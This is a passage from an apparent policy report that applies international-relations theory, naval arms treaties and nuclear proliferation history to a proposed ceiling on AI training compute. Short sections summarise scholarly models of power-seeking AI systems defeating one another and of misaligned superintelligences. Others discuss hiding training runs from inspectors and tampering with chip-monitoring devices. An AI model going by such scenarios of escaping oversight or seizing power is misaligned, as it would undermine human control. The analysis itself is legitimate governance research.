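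Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) adds that war becomes more likely as the distribution of power moves away from the distribution of benefits. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.9 and already has 0.9 of the benefits, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. B has 0.1 and would expect nothing from war, so it has no reason to fight. If B catches up and A's chance of winning falls to 0.5, war is worth 0.4 to B, four times what it has. A can still prevent war by reducing its own share to between 0.4 and 0.6, but the two must first agree on how strong B has become.

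A may also want to fight before B catches up. Suppose there are two periods, with p at 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize for both. Fighting at once is worth 1.7 to A (twice 0.9, less the 0.1 lost by fighting). If A waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first period and 0.6 of it in the second, or 1.6 in total. A therefore does better by fighting at once, even if B offers to give up everything in the first period.

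An absolute ceiling causes this kind of shift. In these models, the period when followers are catching up is more dangerous than the parity that follows. In the earlier worked example, the follower takes 18 months to reach the ceiling, and the leader would have that time to consider sabotage or a breakout of its own. A ceiling that preserved the current gaps would avoid this, but followers would have little reason to sign it. The other option is to renegotiate terms, such as access to chips and markets, as the gap closes.

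Uncertainty would be harder to remove. Inspectors can count chips, but a developer can hide its best methods or exaggerate how good they are. Two countries with the same training compute could therefore disagree about who was ahead.

### Why the statistical tests disagree

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the first major statistical test in 1972. They measured each major power's share of population, industry and military strength at five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965, and compared how concentrated these capabilities were with how much war followed. They measured war in nation-months, where one nation-month is one country at war for one month. The results gave each side of the debate some support. In the nineteenth century there was less war when power was spread evenly, but in the twentieth there was less when it was concentrated.

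Wayman thinks part of the confusion comes from using "bipolar" for both the distribution of power and the pattern of alliances, although the two can vary separately. In Wayman's data for 1815 to 1965, the correlation between them is close to zero. Europe went through all four combinations of bipolar or multipolar power and bipolar or multipolar alliances in about fifty years.

| | Loose alliances with many ties across them | Two tight hostile blocs |
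|---|---|---|
| Power spread among several countries | Between the First World War and the rise of Hitler | Second World War |
| Power concentrated in two countries | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

This partly reconciles Waltz, who was thinking mainly of power, with Deutsch and Singer, who were thinking largely of ties. Both sides could be right if the safest system has two dominant powers and loose alliances.

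Wayman classed power as bipolar when the two strongest countries had more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars broke out in those years, so wars were no more frequent than chance would suggest. But three-quarters of those wars were large, while three-quarters of the wars under bipolar power were small. The large ones include both world wars, which strongly affect the result of any test of this kind, and the link between multipolar power and large wars weakens somewhat if the dividing lines are drawn elsewhere. In Wayman's favor, the theory was complete before the data analysis began.

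The evidence on alliances is more mixed. In the twentieth century, less war followed when alliance blocs loosened, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth, more war tended to follow. Bueno de Mesquita got the opposite result from Wayman's for the twentieth century because he counted every state's alliances, not just the major powers'. For 1960, his method treats Finland and Mongolia as a bloc. Adding it to the ten others raises the number of pairs of blocs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would. By his count, the 1950s were among the most multipolar decades on record, while by Wayman's, the decade's alliances were the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars.

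Later work suggests that the number of powers matters less by itself. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when capabilities were moderately concentrated, and less frequent when concentration was very low or very high. Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depends on the other. A forecast for AI would therefore need to account for how unequal developers are as well as how many there are.

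Hopf (1991) objects that Waltz relied on very few cases (the periods before the two world wars and the Cold War) and did not consider other explanations. An obvious one is nuclear weapons, which arrived at about the same time as bipolarity. Hopf looked at Europe from 1495 to 1559, when the number of great powers changed but the level of instability stayed the same. Hopf's explanation is the offense-defense balance, including what leaders believed about it. Christensen and Snyder use the same factor to explain how alliances fail.

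Even the link between parity and war may be partly due to geography. Gibler points out in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that states tend to enter the international system in regional clusters and then develop in similar ways. Neighbors therefore often have similar strength, and the balance between them hardly changes over time. Since neighbors also have the most to quarrel over, equal strength could go with conflict without causing it. This matters for AI because the United States and China are not neighbors, and their gap in AI has been changing every few months.

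Any such test may also be limited in what it can find. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that if uncertainty causes war, then war is partly random to anyone studying it. Governments can see the same balance of power that scholars measure and account for it when they bargain, so what causes a war is whatever they couldn't see. Great-power wars are also rare. *War and Peace* (Levy 2017) counts an average of one per decade over five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. With so few cases, classifying one war differently or moving one cutoff can change the result.

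### What would count as a pole in AI

Scholars don't fully agree on how to count poles even among countries. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a 2024 article on systems with three great powers, Motin counts the United States, China and Russia. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts only the United States and China as poles in AI. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had about 15%. Russia can threaten either country with nuclear weapons but is not a leader in AI.

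Whether a company can be a pole depends on what a pole must be able to do. According to NSI (2019), a great power must be able to coordinate and deploy military or economic power around the globe, in several domains. The largest AI companies meet part of the economic requirement. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These companies could also cut a weaker country off from their models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer as saying that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space.

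But unlike a great power in Waltz's sense, an AI company cannot defend itself. It needs a government's permission to operate and a government's protection for its data centers. Segal describes how the Pentagon, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its model in operations in Iran. The episode shows that a government can put great pressure on a company and may also depend on it. In China, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command.

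For now, companies are not poles. A company could become one if it built a system powerful enough to resist its own government, which is one of the outcomes a compute ceiling is meant to prevent.

On this reading, dozens of developers in two countries would form a bipolar system with many competitors inside each pole. Eight American and four Chinese developers, for example, would form 66 pairs. In 34 of these, both developers are in the same country, where courts and regulators can settle disputes. The other 32 are between countries, and if each government speaks for its own companies, those 32 rivalries become one. Adding another small developer in either country would create twelve new pairs but, like the bloc of Finland and Mongolia, would not change the balance of power.

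Waltz's two watchful powers can each answer for what happens on their own side. A government that can't control its companies can't do this, because a developer that hides a large training run also hides it from its own government. China might then have to decide whether a secret American run was a company's crime or national policy, and might have little time to find out. Treating the world as having two poles also doesn't remove the 34 domestic rivalries, in which companies may still cut corners on safety to get ahead.

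The present system isn't evenly bipolar either. By Segal's figures, the United States has five times China's computing performance, and Parrack's ratio was higher. The world is closer to Wohlforth's single dominant power than to Waltz's pair if power depends on running more copies of a model, but closer to Waltz's pair if it depends on the quality of the best model. Even under a ceiling, the two governments could reasonably disagree about which is stronger, and Fearon considers such disagreements a cause of war.

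### Whether rivals could respond in time

Every theory in which rivals check a leader assumes that the rivals have time to arm themselves or form alliances, both of which are slow. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give the example of missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century's worth of progress would arrive by 2040. The United States would then face sensors far beyond what the designers of its twelve newest missile submarines had planned for, before the last of them had first deployed.

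Alliances wouldn't help much against the leader in computing power. By Segal's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% of the world's total. If they all joined China, the coalition would have 25%, against 75% for the United States. Some of these countries could still matter because they make essential chips or chipmaking equipment, but withholding those hurts a rival over years rather than weeks.

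Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, put the timing problem in a simple form. Their actors are power-seeking AI systems, but the arithmetic could equally apply to countries. The leader can defeat a follower if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the follower is behind, and the other two terms are how long each side takes to prepare and carry out its move. If the follower is three months behind and the leader needs two months, the attack succeeds however quick the defense is. Convergence helps by reducing the lag. But with no lag at all, the attack still succeeds if defense takes longer than attack.

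In one of their illustrations, the lag lasts months, while attack and defense each take days. One AI then defeats the other with a probability of at least 92%. They chose the inputs to show how the method works, so the figure isn't a forecast. The model also assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides cannot bargain, so it cannot represent deterrence. It is more useful for judging when a response would come too late than for judging whether anyone would attack.

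Large organizations adopt new technology slowly, which may give rivals more time than one would expect from the gap between models. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. A country that makes a breakthrough in secret would still have to build weapons around it and train people to use them, and its rivals might notice. This is much less reassuring for cyberattacks, which can use existing equipment.

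### The case for a multipolar AI world

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of having values aligned with ours. Humanity would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome if there were only one system. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as part of a coalition, as small countries do.

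The argument depends on the systems failing independently. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). But if developers all use similar training methods, or distill each other's models, one mistake could affect all ten, and the chance could stay near 10%. This problem is worse if developers reach the ceiling by copying the same leader. At least one of ten independent systems would also almost certainly be misaligned, so much depends on whether an aligned system can protect people from a misaligned one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders, and say that if such wars are likely enough, a single system might be better.

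The think tank Chatham House makes a more practical case, about markets and governments rather than superintelligence. If more countries had capable AI industries, the United States, China and a few companies would have less power to threaten to cut off others' access. Buyers would have more choice, and developers would be less likely to share blind spots. Segal finds similar hopes among middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states, but doubts that they can catch up if the best models still need enormous computing power and begin to improve themselves. A compute ceiling would limit both, so it would make a multipolar AI world more likely.

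Chatham House also worries that in such a world some countries might sell AI tools for attack and advertise their lack of safeguards, much as a few now supply spyware to governments that can't make their own. Countries that stop depending on each other's technology would also have less reason for restraint, because they would have less fear of an attack spreading back to them. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Russian-linked hackers aimed at Ukraine, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide and hurt Russian organizations as well.

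This last objection challenges Deutsch and Singer's central expectation that more powers would mean more ties that cut across each conflict. Many governments now want their own AI industries so that they depend less on others, so the number of powers could grow while the ties between them weaken. In Wayman's terms, power would spread without the mixed loyalties that are supposed to make this safe. The ceiling could also become harder to maintain as more countries have an AI industry to protect. Chatham House expects countries that build AI to rely less on regulation for their influence, and notes that the European Union has already delayed parts of its AI Act out of concern for its own companies.

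## Historical cases of capped competition and the spread of weapons

No group of countries has limited AI training, so the closest evidence about how a compute ceiling would work comes from weapons. In the 1920s the main naval powers limited the size of each cruiser but not how many they could build. Since 1945 about thirty countries have gained the ability to make material for a nuclear bomb, though most never built one.

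### A limit on each cruiser but not on their number

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop an expensive race in battleships. They limited the size of each battleship and aircraft carrier, and each country's total tonnage of these ships (*Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1922). For smaller warships they set only a per-ship limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The largest of these were cruisers, fast ships that guarded trade routes and scouted for the battle fleet.

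| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | US total | Japanese total | Most full-size ships (US, Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battle cruisers | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 15, 9 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, 8-inch guns | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 5, 3 |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None | None | No limit |

The limits on battleships held for over a decade. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the United States alone gave up 15 ships that it was building or had just launched. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the negotiators argued so heatedly over a total limit for cruisers that they dropped the idea and set only a limit for each ship. They based that limit on Britain's Hawkins class, which was unusually large for its day.

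The maximum soon became the standard size. Many cruisers of the First World War had displaced only 4,000 or 5,000 tons, but a navy that built such a ship now risked meeting one twice as large. Navies then began to compete on numbers. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to patrol its empire but, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, could not afford that many of the largest kind. It tried to get the size limit lowered at a conference in Geneva in 1927. The Americans had few overseas bases and wanted big ships with a long range, so the conference failed, and in 1929 Congress authorized 15 more large cruisers.

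Some navies also cheated on weight. Italy's Zara class and Japan's Myōkō class exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly 10 to 15%, while American designers were so careful that their first two treaty cruisers were about 900 tons under it. The treaty had no inspectors, and a ship's weight is hard to judge by eye. Still, an extra 15% did not change the naval balance much, and it would not matter much in AI either. If efficiency triples each year, 15% more training compute is equivalent to about six weeks of progress in methods. A secret training run at a hundred times the limit would be much more serious.

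A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on each training run, like the limit on cruisers, restricts the size of each unit but not the total. The ceiling is the same for everyone, which makes it easier to agree on. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the equivalent of the number of cruisers is the computing power available to run copies and experiments. If governments cannot compete by training larger models, they may compete harder by building data centers.

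Limits can also shift effort toward whatever they restrict less. According to a U.S. Navy history, the treaty encouraged countries to convert unfinished battleships and battle cruisers into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Two decades later, carriers mattered more than the battleships the negotiators had mostly argued about. A ceiling on training compute might similarly lead developers to devote more computing power to longer reasoning each time someone uses a model.

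A compute ceiling resembles the cruiser limit least in how quickly efficiency improves. A 10,000-ton cruiser of 1935 was better than one of 1925, but not by orders of magnitude. If training efficiency triples each year, a training run of fixed size would yield almost 60,000 times as much effective compute after ten years.

### The London treaty and Japan's withdrawal

In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan finally agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (reproduced on NavWeaps).

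| Total tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All of these | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan's naval staff thought it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The treaty gave Japan that ratio overall, but not in the large cruisers the staff cared about most, and many officers and nationalists considered it a humiliation. Later that year, a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the treaty.

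The new totals also had a loophole. They were tightest for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, so Japan designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly that caliber and declared the ships at 8,500 tons, well below their real weight. The United States and Britain responded by building large cruisers with 6-inch guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the Mogami class's guns with 8-inch ones.

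France and Italy did not accept the totals, which worried Britain. The treaty therefore allowed a signatory to raise its own total if it felt threatened by what an outsider was building. A compute ceiling would need a similar provision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips for a training run at the limit, and recommends that members be able to withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about four months. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, but a large warship took years to build.

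In 1934 Japan demanded the same total tonnage as the United States and Britain. Both refused, because they had more than one ocean to defend and an equal total would have made Japan the strongest power in its own region. Japan gave notice that December that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it walked out of the next conference in January 1936. The treaty ended for all members once one left, so its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that year, but it went back to limiting only individual ships.

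A cap on totals needs agreed shares, and a follower that is gaining strength will eventually object to its share. The shares would be even harder to settle in AI, because the American lead over China in computing power is at least five to one, compared with the naval ratio of five to three. If an agreement froze the current ratio, China would have more to complain about than Japan did, and if it allowed equal totals, the United States would have to give up most of its advantage. Japan might have left any treaty, though, whatever the ratio, because it had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and its armed forces were taking control of its politics.

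### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Kenneth Waltz thought two great powers safer than several, but in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) he argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely. He reasoned that a country with a few warheads that can survive a surprise attack can do more damage to an attacker than any conquest is worth. Even the possibility of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. Once both sides can retaliate, it hardly matters who has more weapons, so even poor countries can afford enough and have no reason to race.

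Waltz argued that a better nuclear missile on one side leaves the other side's missiles as deadly as before, because missiles mostly do not fight each other. Battleships, in contrast, are built to fight each other, so when Britain launched the Dreadnought in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete.

AI looks more like the Dreadnought. In a cyberattack, one side's model looks for flaws in software that the other side's model is trying to protect, and the better model may win. Small differences between developers could then matter a great deal, and rough parity would not make rivals indifferent to relative strength in the way Waltz expected. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable, but that there may be no comparable reason for restraint if an AI lead can become a permanent monopoly.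 Waltz's argument would apply better if a country with a slightly worse model could still do unacceptable harm to one with the best.

Waltz also opposed a rapid spread of nuclear weapons. By his count, only seven countries had acquired them in 35 years, including India and Israel, and he thought this slowness fortunate because it gave each country time to learn caution. Convergence under a compute ceiling would probably be faster than he wanted, because many followers could reach the limit at about the same time.

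Waltz was too optimistic about arms races. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article, points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums on conventional forces throughout the Cold War despite their nuclear weapons.

The best-known reply, political scientist Scott Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* (a revised version of a 1994 article), accepts that nuclear war would be against every country's interest but doubts that countries reliably act on their interests. Armed forces follow routines, protect their own budgets and tend to learn only after something has gone wrong. Sagan found problems with meeting all three requirements for deterrence: nobody may attack while a rival is still building its first weapons, each arsenal must be able to survive an attack, and there must be no accidental or unauthorized launch.

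In 1954 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told the government that they could guarantee victory over the Soviet Union only if war came before the Soviets had plenty of nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower did not want such a war, but a leader with less control over the military, or less sense, might have. Sagan's example of vulnerability is Egypt's air force in 1967, which had twice as many combat aircraft as Israel's. The Egyptian dawn patrols always ended at 7:30, so Israel attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were having breakfast, and destroyed most of the planes.

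During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a radar operator loaded a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and American officers briefly believed that a missile was about to hit Tampa. In Greenland, the U.S. Air Force kept a bomber circling over a warning radar so that its crew could check whether the Soviets had destroyed the station. If the bomber had crashed and one of its thermonuclear weapons had gone off, the explosion would have produced false evidence of a Soviet attack.

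Sagan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex (their parts interact in ways nobody planned) and tightly coupled (one event follows another too fast to stop). Sagan expected new nuclear states to be worse than the superpowers at preventing accidents, because they would be poorer, more secretive and often next door to their enemies. United Nations inspectors thought Iraq's bomb design was so unstable that the bomb might go off if it fell from a desk.

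So far there has been no accidental nuclear explosion and no nuclear war. This fits Waltz's prediction but doesn't refute Sagan's, which was about what becomes likely over time. The blog Arms Control Wonk, in *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate unfair because Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz needs to be right every time. This asymmetry is a good reason to be careful, but not evidence about how likely an accident is.

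Sagan's argument applies to AI better than Waltz's does because it is about organizations, and AI companies are organizations with secrets, competing departments, and heavy pressure to move fast. But people use AI models all day, while a nuclear weapon sits in storage and almost never gets a real test of its safety. AI developers should therefore see many small failures before a large one, which gives them more chances to learn if they report the failures honestly.

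### Why so few countries built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Sixty years later there were nine, as Sagan notes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, so ten countries in total have built their own.

Part of the error came from overestimating how many countries could build nuclear weapons. Waltz cited an estimate from around 1980 that more than forty could. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) later counted only 31 countries that had operated plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, the hardest part of a bomb program, at any time from 1939 to 2012. Sagan (2010) criticized similar exaggerations, such as Greenpeace's claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months. Forecasts of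 who could soon train a frontier model might go wrong in the same way if they count a country's chips but ignore whether it has people who can use them.

The larger error was to assume that countries able to build the bomb would want to. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, distinguishes three motives: a security threat, domestic interests that profit from a program, and prestige. In many countries, none of these was strong enough. Waltz observed that most felt fairly safe with their neighbors, and that South Korean officials expected to lose more in American support than they would gain from a bomb.

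Outside pressure also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build them and accepted international inspections, a degree of outside control that Finke calls unprecedented. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian reactors provide knowledge useful for building weapons but also make a secret weapons program easier to notice, and that a country dependent on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

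Kennedy's forecast was wrong for reasons that mostly do not apply to AI. Sanctions could still restrain some developers, because countries that rely on American chips and cloud services could lose a lot, much like countries that import reactor fuel. But a nuclear bomb earns no money, while a model just under the ceiling can earn billions, so companies would want such a model even if their government felt perfectly safe. A bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very difficult to make and cannot be copied. Training a model takes scarce chips, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can copy them.

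The countries with the most to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons also resisted it most. Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, argues that proliferation mainly hurts powerful countries, because it limits where they can use their conventional forces, and that weaker countries can even benefit. A compute ceiling would probably produce the same split, with the leader more worried about convergence than the followers. The United States and the Soviet Union could pressure other countries partly because they both opposed proliferation. If China sees itself as a follower in AI, it may not help apply similar pressure.

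### What the statistics can show about nuclear weapons and war

Several researchers have tested whether nuclear weapons prevent war. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of countries in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was much less likely when both had them, and more likely when only one did. If this finding is right, it is good evidence that equality is safer than a one-sided lead.

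An earlier finding that pairs of nuclear states are much less likely to fight wars with each other may not be right. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they consider more appropriate and found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They also note that the earlier result was extreme, since it implied that these pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war.

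The history is too short to support a number like that. By a rough count, pairs of nuclear states had accumulated only about 700 years by 2000, counting each pair once for every year it existed. Many of those years belong to allies such as Britain and France. If each pair would have had a 0.1% chance of war per year without nuclear weapons, the chance of no war in 700 years would be about 50% (0.999^700), and the peace would be very weak evidence that the weapons prevented war. If the chance had been 0.5% per year, the probability of peace would have been only 3%, and the peace would be some evidence that the weapons helped. Nobody knows which assumption is closer. India and Pakistan also fought in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, so whether there was peace at all depends on whether that conflict counts as a war.

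The findings on pairs of countries where only one has nuclear weapons are also shaky. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs, though not more war, and suggested that countries expand their interests after they get the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzes their data with different assumptions about how countries differ and finds that the effect is not robust.

Even if equality prevents direct war, rivals may fight in other ways. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them. That is discouraging for AI, since a government can easily hide its part in a cyberattack by using a criminal group.

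*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) examines how countries behave in military disputes depending on how long they have had nuclear weapons. New nuclear states are more likely to respond in kind to a challenge, and their opponents are more likely to respond in kind to them. Over time the effect reverses. This may be the most relevant result for convergence, because a compute ceiling could create many newcomers at once. Since the permitted models would keep improving, perhaps none of them would have time to get used to what they had.

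All of these studies are about governments. They include no data on companies, which have no army to retaliate with, or on individuals who download a model, who have no territory for others to threaten.

### Standing just short of the bomb

A developer at the compute ceiling could go further but has agreed not to. The nuclear equivalent is latency, the ability to build a bomb without having one. Of the 31 latent countries that Fuhrmann and Tkach identified, 21 never built a weapon. Some of them, such as Japan and Germany, have stayed close to having one for decades, so it is possible for many parties to stay just below a limit.

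It is less clear whether nuclear latency makes countries safer. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, test two views against data on military and bargaining outcomes. Latency might serve as a "virtual deterrent" and a bargaining chip, or it might deter nobody and invite sanctions and preventive strikes. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives three ways latency could deter. A country can threaten to build a bomb if others provoke it, threaten to build one during a war and use it later, or leave rivals in doubt about whether it already has one. An AI developer at the compute ceiling could use all three. The last is the most worrying, because a developer that is unsure whether a rival has already broken the limit has a reason to break it too.

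*Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012), a study of armed conflict from 1945 to 2001, found that a country's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons. The risk drops sharply once it has them, but a summary for the Rising Powers Initiative adds that it does not fall below the risk for countries that never tried to get them. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found a similar pattern in international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states held back from serious violence, while countries with nuclear weapons programs had more crises. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

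Countries often seek nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies, so their weapons programs probably do not explain all of the hostility they face. Japan and Germany also show that other countries can tolerate a country's ability to build nuclear weapons if they believe it intends to stop short of building them. Under a compute ceiling, it would therefore matter a great deal whether rivals could tell a developer that intended to stay within the limit from one that was preparing to exceed it. If they couldn't, they might consider sabotage, which some proposals for AI deterrence rely on.

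Latency's one clear advantage is safety. Sagan observed that most of the safety problems stay dormant until a country assembles its weapons, and he wanted the United States and Russia to keep warheads apart from missiles for the same reason. But this would help only with AI systems that nobody has trained yet. The models just below the ceiling would already be trained and in use, and could cause accidents from the first day.

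In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) doubted that a world of latent nuclear states would be stable. He thought the useful question about a country is how many weapons it could build and how quickly, and that abolition would leave a dozen countries able to rebuild within weeks or months. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", in which each government would expect the others to start building and would hurry to be first. Whoever got the first few weapons could bomb the others' facilities or demand that they stop, so all of them would keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of targets.

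A compute ceiling could be broken faster than a disarmament agreement, because a disarmed country would have to reassemble its weapons program, while AI companies would already have data centers running to serve customers. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and a hundred times that in a month. If a ceiling only forbade large runs and nobody monitored the chips, there would be very little time to respond to a violation.

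Schelling's argument depends on the first few weapons being decisive, which is plausible for nuclear bombs against an unarmed enemy. A model trained with a hundred times the permitted compute might be decisive too, especially if it could speed up further AI research, but its owner might also need months to turn it into military power. Schelling was also comparing abolition with keeping arsenals that had gone more than sixty years without a nuclear attack, and it had taken the United States about two decades just to work out how to make its forces reasonably safe from surprise attack. AI has no such alternative, because without a ceiling developers would go back to an open race.

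One of Schelling's suggestions might work better for AI than for nuclear weapons. If a disarmed world began to rearm, he thought, the rivals might just manage to agree to each build a small arsenal under the inspections already in place. Parties to a compute ceiling could agree in advance that if inspectors caught one of them training above the limit, the others could train up to the same level. A violator would then expect to keep its lead only until the others caught up. But each violation would raise the ceiling for everyone, so a government that wanted a higher ceiling could get one by cheating.

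## Mathematical models of accidents, races and breakout

The simplest argument against having many developers near a ceiling is that each one is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each of n developers has the same chance p of causing a disaster in some period, and that one developer's disaster has no bearing on another's. All of them avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is

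1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this is about 5% for 5 developers and 39% for 50.

### Shared causes and unequal risks

Real developers would not have equal risks, and their failures would not be independent. The table shows how much this matters.

| Assumption | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent risk of 1% | 5% | 39% |
| Half of each developer's 1% comes from a cause that strikes all of them at once | 3% | 23% |
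| All of each developer's 1% comes from such a cause | 1% | 1% |
| The first 5 have a risk of 1% each, and any newcomers 0.1% | 5% | 9% |
| The first 5 have a risk of 1% each, and any newcomers 3% | 5% | 76% |
| The developers split a fixed total of 5% equally | 5% | 5% |

Developers that had all copied the same leader would tend to fail together or not at all, which lowers the chance that anyone fails. But a shared failure would be worse, since there might be no safe system left to help contain it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that at least one of several AIs turns out aligned assumes that failures are independent. The counting argument against having several AIs makes the same assumption, so it would be inconsistent to grant it to only one of them.

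How careful the newcomers are can matter more than how many there are. Going from 5 developers to 50 raises the total risk to 9% if the newcomers are ten times safer than the incumbents, and to 76% if they are three times more dangerous. The last row of the table would apply if the danger depended on the total amount of frontier research, regardless of how many organizations shared it. Nobody has measured p for any real developer, though past incidents give some indication.

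The same formula gives the chance that random inspections detect tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in device that reports how the owner uses them, and consider a cheater who tampers with some of these devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand at random, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999^1000). A large secret training run needs many chips, so these tests could well expose it. Stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, which the tests would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding.

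### When the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A developer can also cause harm by making an honest mistake about what is good for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want the best for everyone, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive. If the true value is negative, the action still happens if even one member mistakenly thinks it is positive, though the group's average estimate may be quite accurate.

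In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The table gives the chance that someone takes a harmful action, assuming the errors are normally distributed. Harm is measured in standard deviations of the error, and one standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error.

| People able to act | Harm as large as a typical error | Harm twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
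| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 12 | 87% | 24% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 68% |

One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The nearest equivalent under a compute ceiling is publishing a model's weights. If twelve developers had similar models and eleven thought publication too dangerous, the twelfth could still publish, and nobody could take the weights back.

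Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when any one of several people can act alone, each should hold back unless their own estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one version of the model, where true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations with two people and 1 with four. People can apply this rule without talking to each other, but they need some idea of how many others could act. The reverse problem arises when any one member can block an action. A treaty that every country must ratify depends on whichever country likes it least, which is a reason to start with few members.

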